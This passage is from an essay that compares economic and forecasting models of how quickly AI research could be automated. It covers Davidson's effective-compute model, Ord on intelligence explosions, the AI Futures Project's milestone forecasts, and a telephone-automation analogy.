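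Jones and Tonetti also describe a whole economy, including kindergartens and the rewiring of old houses. AI research involves much less work of that kind, so it could be fully automated decades before the economy is. The hard-to-automate part of research is more like the example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), where a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

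### The replies

An earlier version of the paper put extra output at only 4% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) accepts it as an account of past growth but doubts that it will change any AI optimist's mind, for reasons that include these:

- New ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back.
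- The model has one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI.
- Its settings come from more than 40 years of data, and AI may change the way ideas arise, for instance by making old research easier to find and combine.
- It has no digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human population.

The last point seems the strongest. Growth in the model is slow because human labour grows slowly, and a company that can copy a competent worker no longer faces that limit. The first point is weaker than it looks, because companies have always aimed research at their bottlenecks, as IBM did with FORTRAN and Bell did with billing. The historical rate of automation therefore already includes the effect of doing so. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

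The blog Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. It forecasts that by about 2030 machines will outdo people at the physical and social tasks that economic growth still depends on. Growth would then reach at least 30% a year by 2040, about three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster version, though energy and other shortages would still limit it. The disagreement is about when robots will arrive, and the blog does not dispute the mathematics. It also fairly objects that the industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of recent AI.

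Davidson and colleagues reach a less restrictive result from similar assumptions. Their model allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026).

### Models that expect a fast finish

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, was an early attempt to model the whole transition. It measures progress in effective computing power, which is the computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson assumed that some amount of effective computing power would be enough for AI that could do all mental work, and he estimated that amount starting from estimates of the computing done by the human brain. He assumed a smaller amount would be enough for AI that could do 20% of the tasks in AI research. The time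 from partial to full automation is the gap between the two amounts divided by the speed of progress, which increases as AI does more of the work.

A thousandfold gap, for example, would take three years to cross if effective computing power grew tenfold a year, and less if AI sped up that growth. The framework is easy to follow but depends on the size of the gap, which nobody could observe in 2023. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with newer data the same model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

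Forethought, a research group where Davidson later worked, studied what happens after full automation. Tadepalli notes that Eth and Davidson start from AI research that is already fully automated, so they need no gap between partial and full automation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the reasoning behind this kind of model. The number of artificial researchers equals the available computing power multiplied by AI's efficiency. Better software therefore increases the number of artificial researchers, who then improve the software further.

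Whether progress accelerates depends on how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, a number usually called *r*. Each doubling in the pace of research takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows examples in which the first doubling takes six months and computing power stays fixed.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
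|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.7 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 13 years |

The first row is close to the assumption behind AI 2027, and the last is close to the middle estimate in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model. A modest change in *r* therefore makes the difference between an explosion and a slowdown, and nobody has measured *r* for fully automated research. In 38% of the 2025 model's simulations, doublings got shorter even without more computing power or better coding. Growing computing power would shorten the times in the slower rows.

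Ord objects that such models ignore the time between one AI system and the successor it helps to build. In the first row of the table, the tenth doubling takes about a week, which is less than a large training run usually needs. Ord shows that progress can rise towards a vertical line on a graph only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. If that time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes vertical. The practical difference may be small if each generation brings a large enough improvement. It matters more for regulators, because a law could set a minimum time between generations.

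### The AI Futures Project's numbers

The AI Futures Project divides the transition into stages and ends each of the first two with a milestone. The leading company reaches the first when it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools, and the second when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. These milestones correspond to what Cotra calls parity, so people could still be contributing when a company passes them. To get from the first to the second, AI has to improve its research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

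The project's forecast of the first milestone originally depended on METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised this because a single setting in the 33-parameter model, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters.

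In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a forecast with a different starting point, how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that AI doubles their speed today and that the first milestone needs a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus 1) would have to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. If each doubling takes five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, the milestone would arrive after 21 months, in the spring of 2028. If each takes 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it would arrive after 15 months, in late 2027.

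The present speed-up is the best-supported of these numbers, but it is still uncertain. Kokotajlo considered evidence ranging from METR's trial, which gave about 1.04 at the low end, to an Anthropic staff survey, which gave an average of 4. The 20-fold threshold comes from the project's own model and its members' judgement. Two other methods, based on company revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same few people chose the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they expected.

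The project also added the time training runs take, which made the later stages slower. Another forecaster there, Brendan Halstead, gave a one-in-four chance that unknown steps would make it take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect the second milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

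At the end of 2025, Lifland's middle estimate for the easier first milestone was mid-2032. The group has therefore brought its forecast forward by about five years in eleven months, while also moving to a harder milestone. Some of this change is a proper response to surprising data, but it also means that one new measurement with a wide margin of error can move the forecast by more than a year.

| Model | Gap to full automation | Where the gap comes from | Resulting speed |
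|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | from 20% to 100% of tasks, in effective computing power | judgement, anchored to the brain | human-level AI in 2040, or by the early 2030s with newer data |
| Eth and Davidson | none, because it starts from full automation | not needed | faster and faster if *r* is above one |
| Tadepalli | never quite closes | time horizons and the spread of task lengths | explosion in 49% of simulations |
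| AI Futures Project | from a 2-fold to a 20-fold coding speed-up, then research taste | surveys, revenue, time horizons and judgement | probably in 2027 |
| Jones and Tonetti | from 81% of tasks in 2023 | an AI tool's estimates of US automation since 1950 | growth of 2.5% by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 |

In Tadepalli's row, an explosion occurs although machines never do every task, because the human share shrinks fast enough that the remaining human work stops holding back the rest. If the human share really does shrink that smoothly, the date of full automation is less important than the models built around it imply.

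### Could the telephone set a number?

None of these models uses a number from telephone switching or any other single trade. The AI Futures Project looks at how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to expert performance on various tests, and applies that record to research taste. Jones and Tonetti use data from whole industries. A forecaster could use a single case in at least two ways.

Past cases of automation could help estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Ryckman recalled that FORTRAN cut programming effort at General Motors by a factor of between 5 and 10, and the cost of a typical job by a factor of 2.5. If programming had made up two-thirds of the cost, a tenfold cut in effort fits a σ of zero and a fivefold cut fits one of about 0.5. Tadepalli's assumed value for AI research, 0.61, would give a 2.6-fold saving with the fivefold cut, which is too close to 2.5 to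 rule out. Ryckman's figures are therefore consistent with every value of σ in use, though better cost records from several such changes might narrow the range.

The other is to estimate the gap. AT&T needed 73 years to get from its first dial exchange in 1919 to nationwide speech recognition for collect calls in 1992. If its machines gained on people at between 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points a year, the two rates in Jones and Tonetti's model, their advantage doubled roughly 4 to 10 times over that period. If AI's advantage doubled every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported for time horizons in November 2026, the same number of doublings would take 14 to 36 months. At the slower rates that Tadepalli cites for time horizons, one doubling every four to seven months, they would take 15 to 70 months.

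The range of 14 to 36 months is close to what the AI Futures Project's settings imply, but it is much less reliable than it looks. Doubling the time horizon is not the same as doubling productivity, and nobody has measured how fast telephone equipment improved. Faster switches would not have been enough for AT&T either, because they could not have understood a spoken "yes". AT&T had to wait for speech recognition, and a count of doublings does not account for the need for a different invention.
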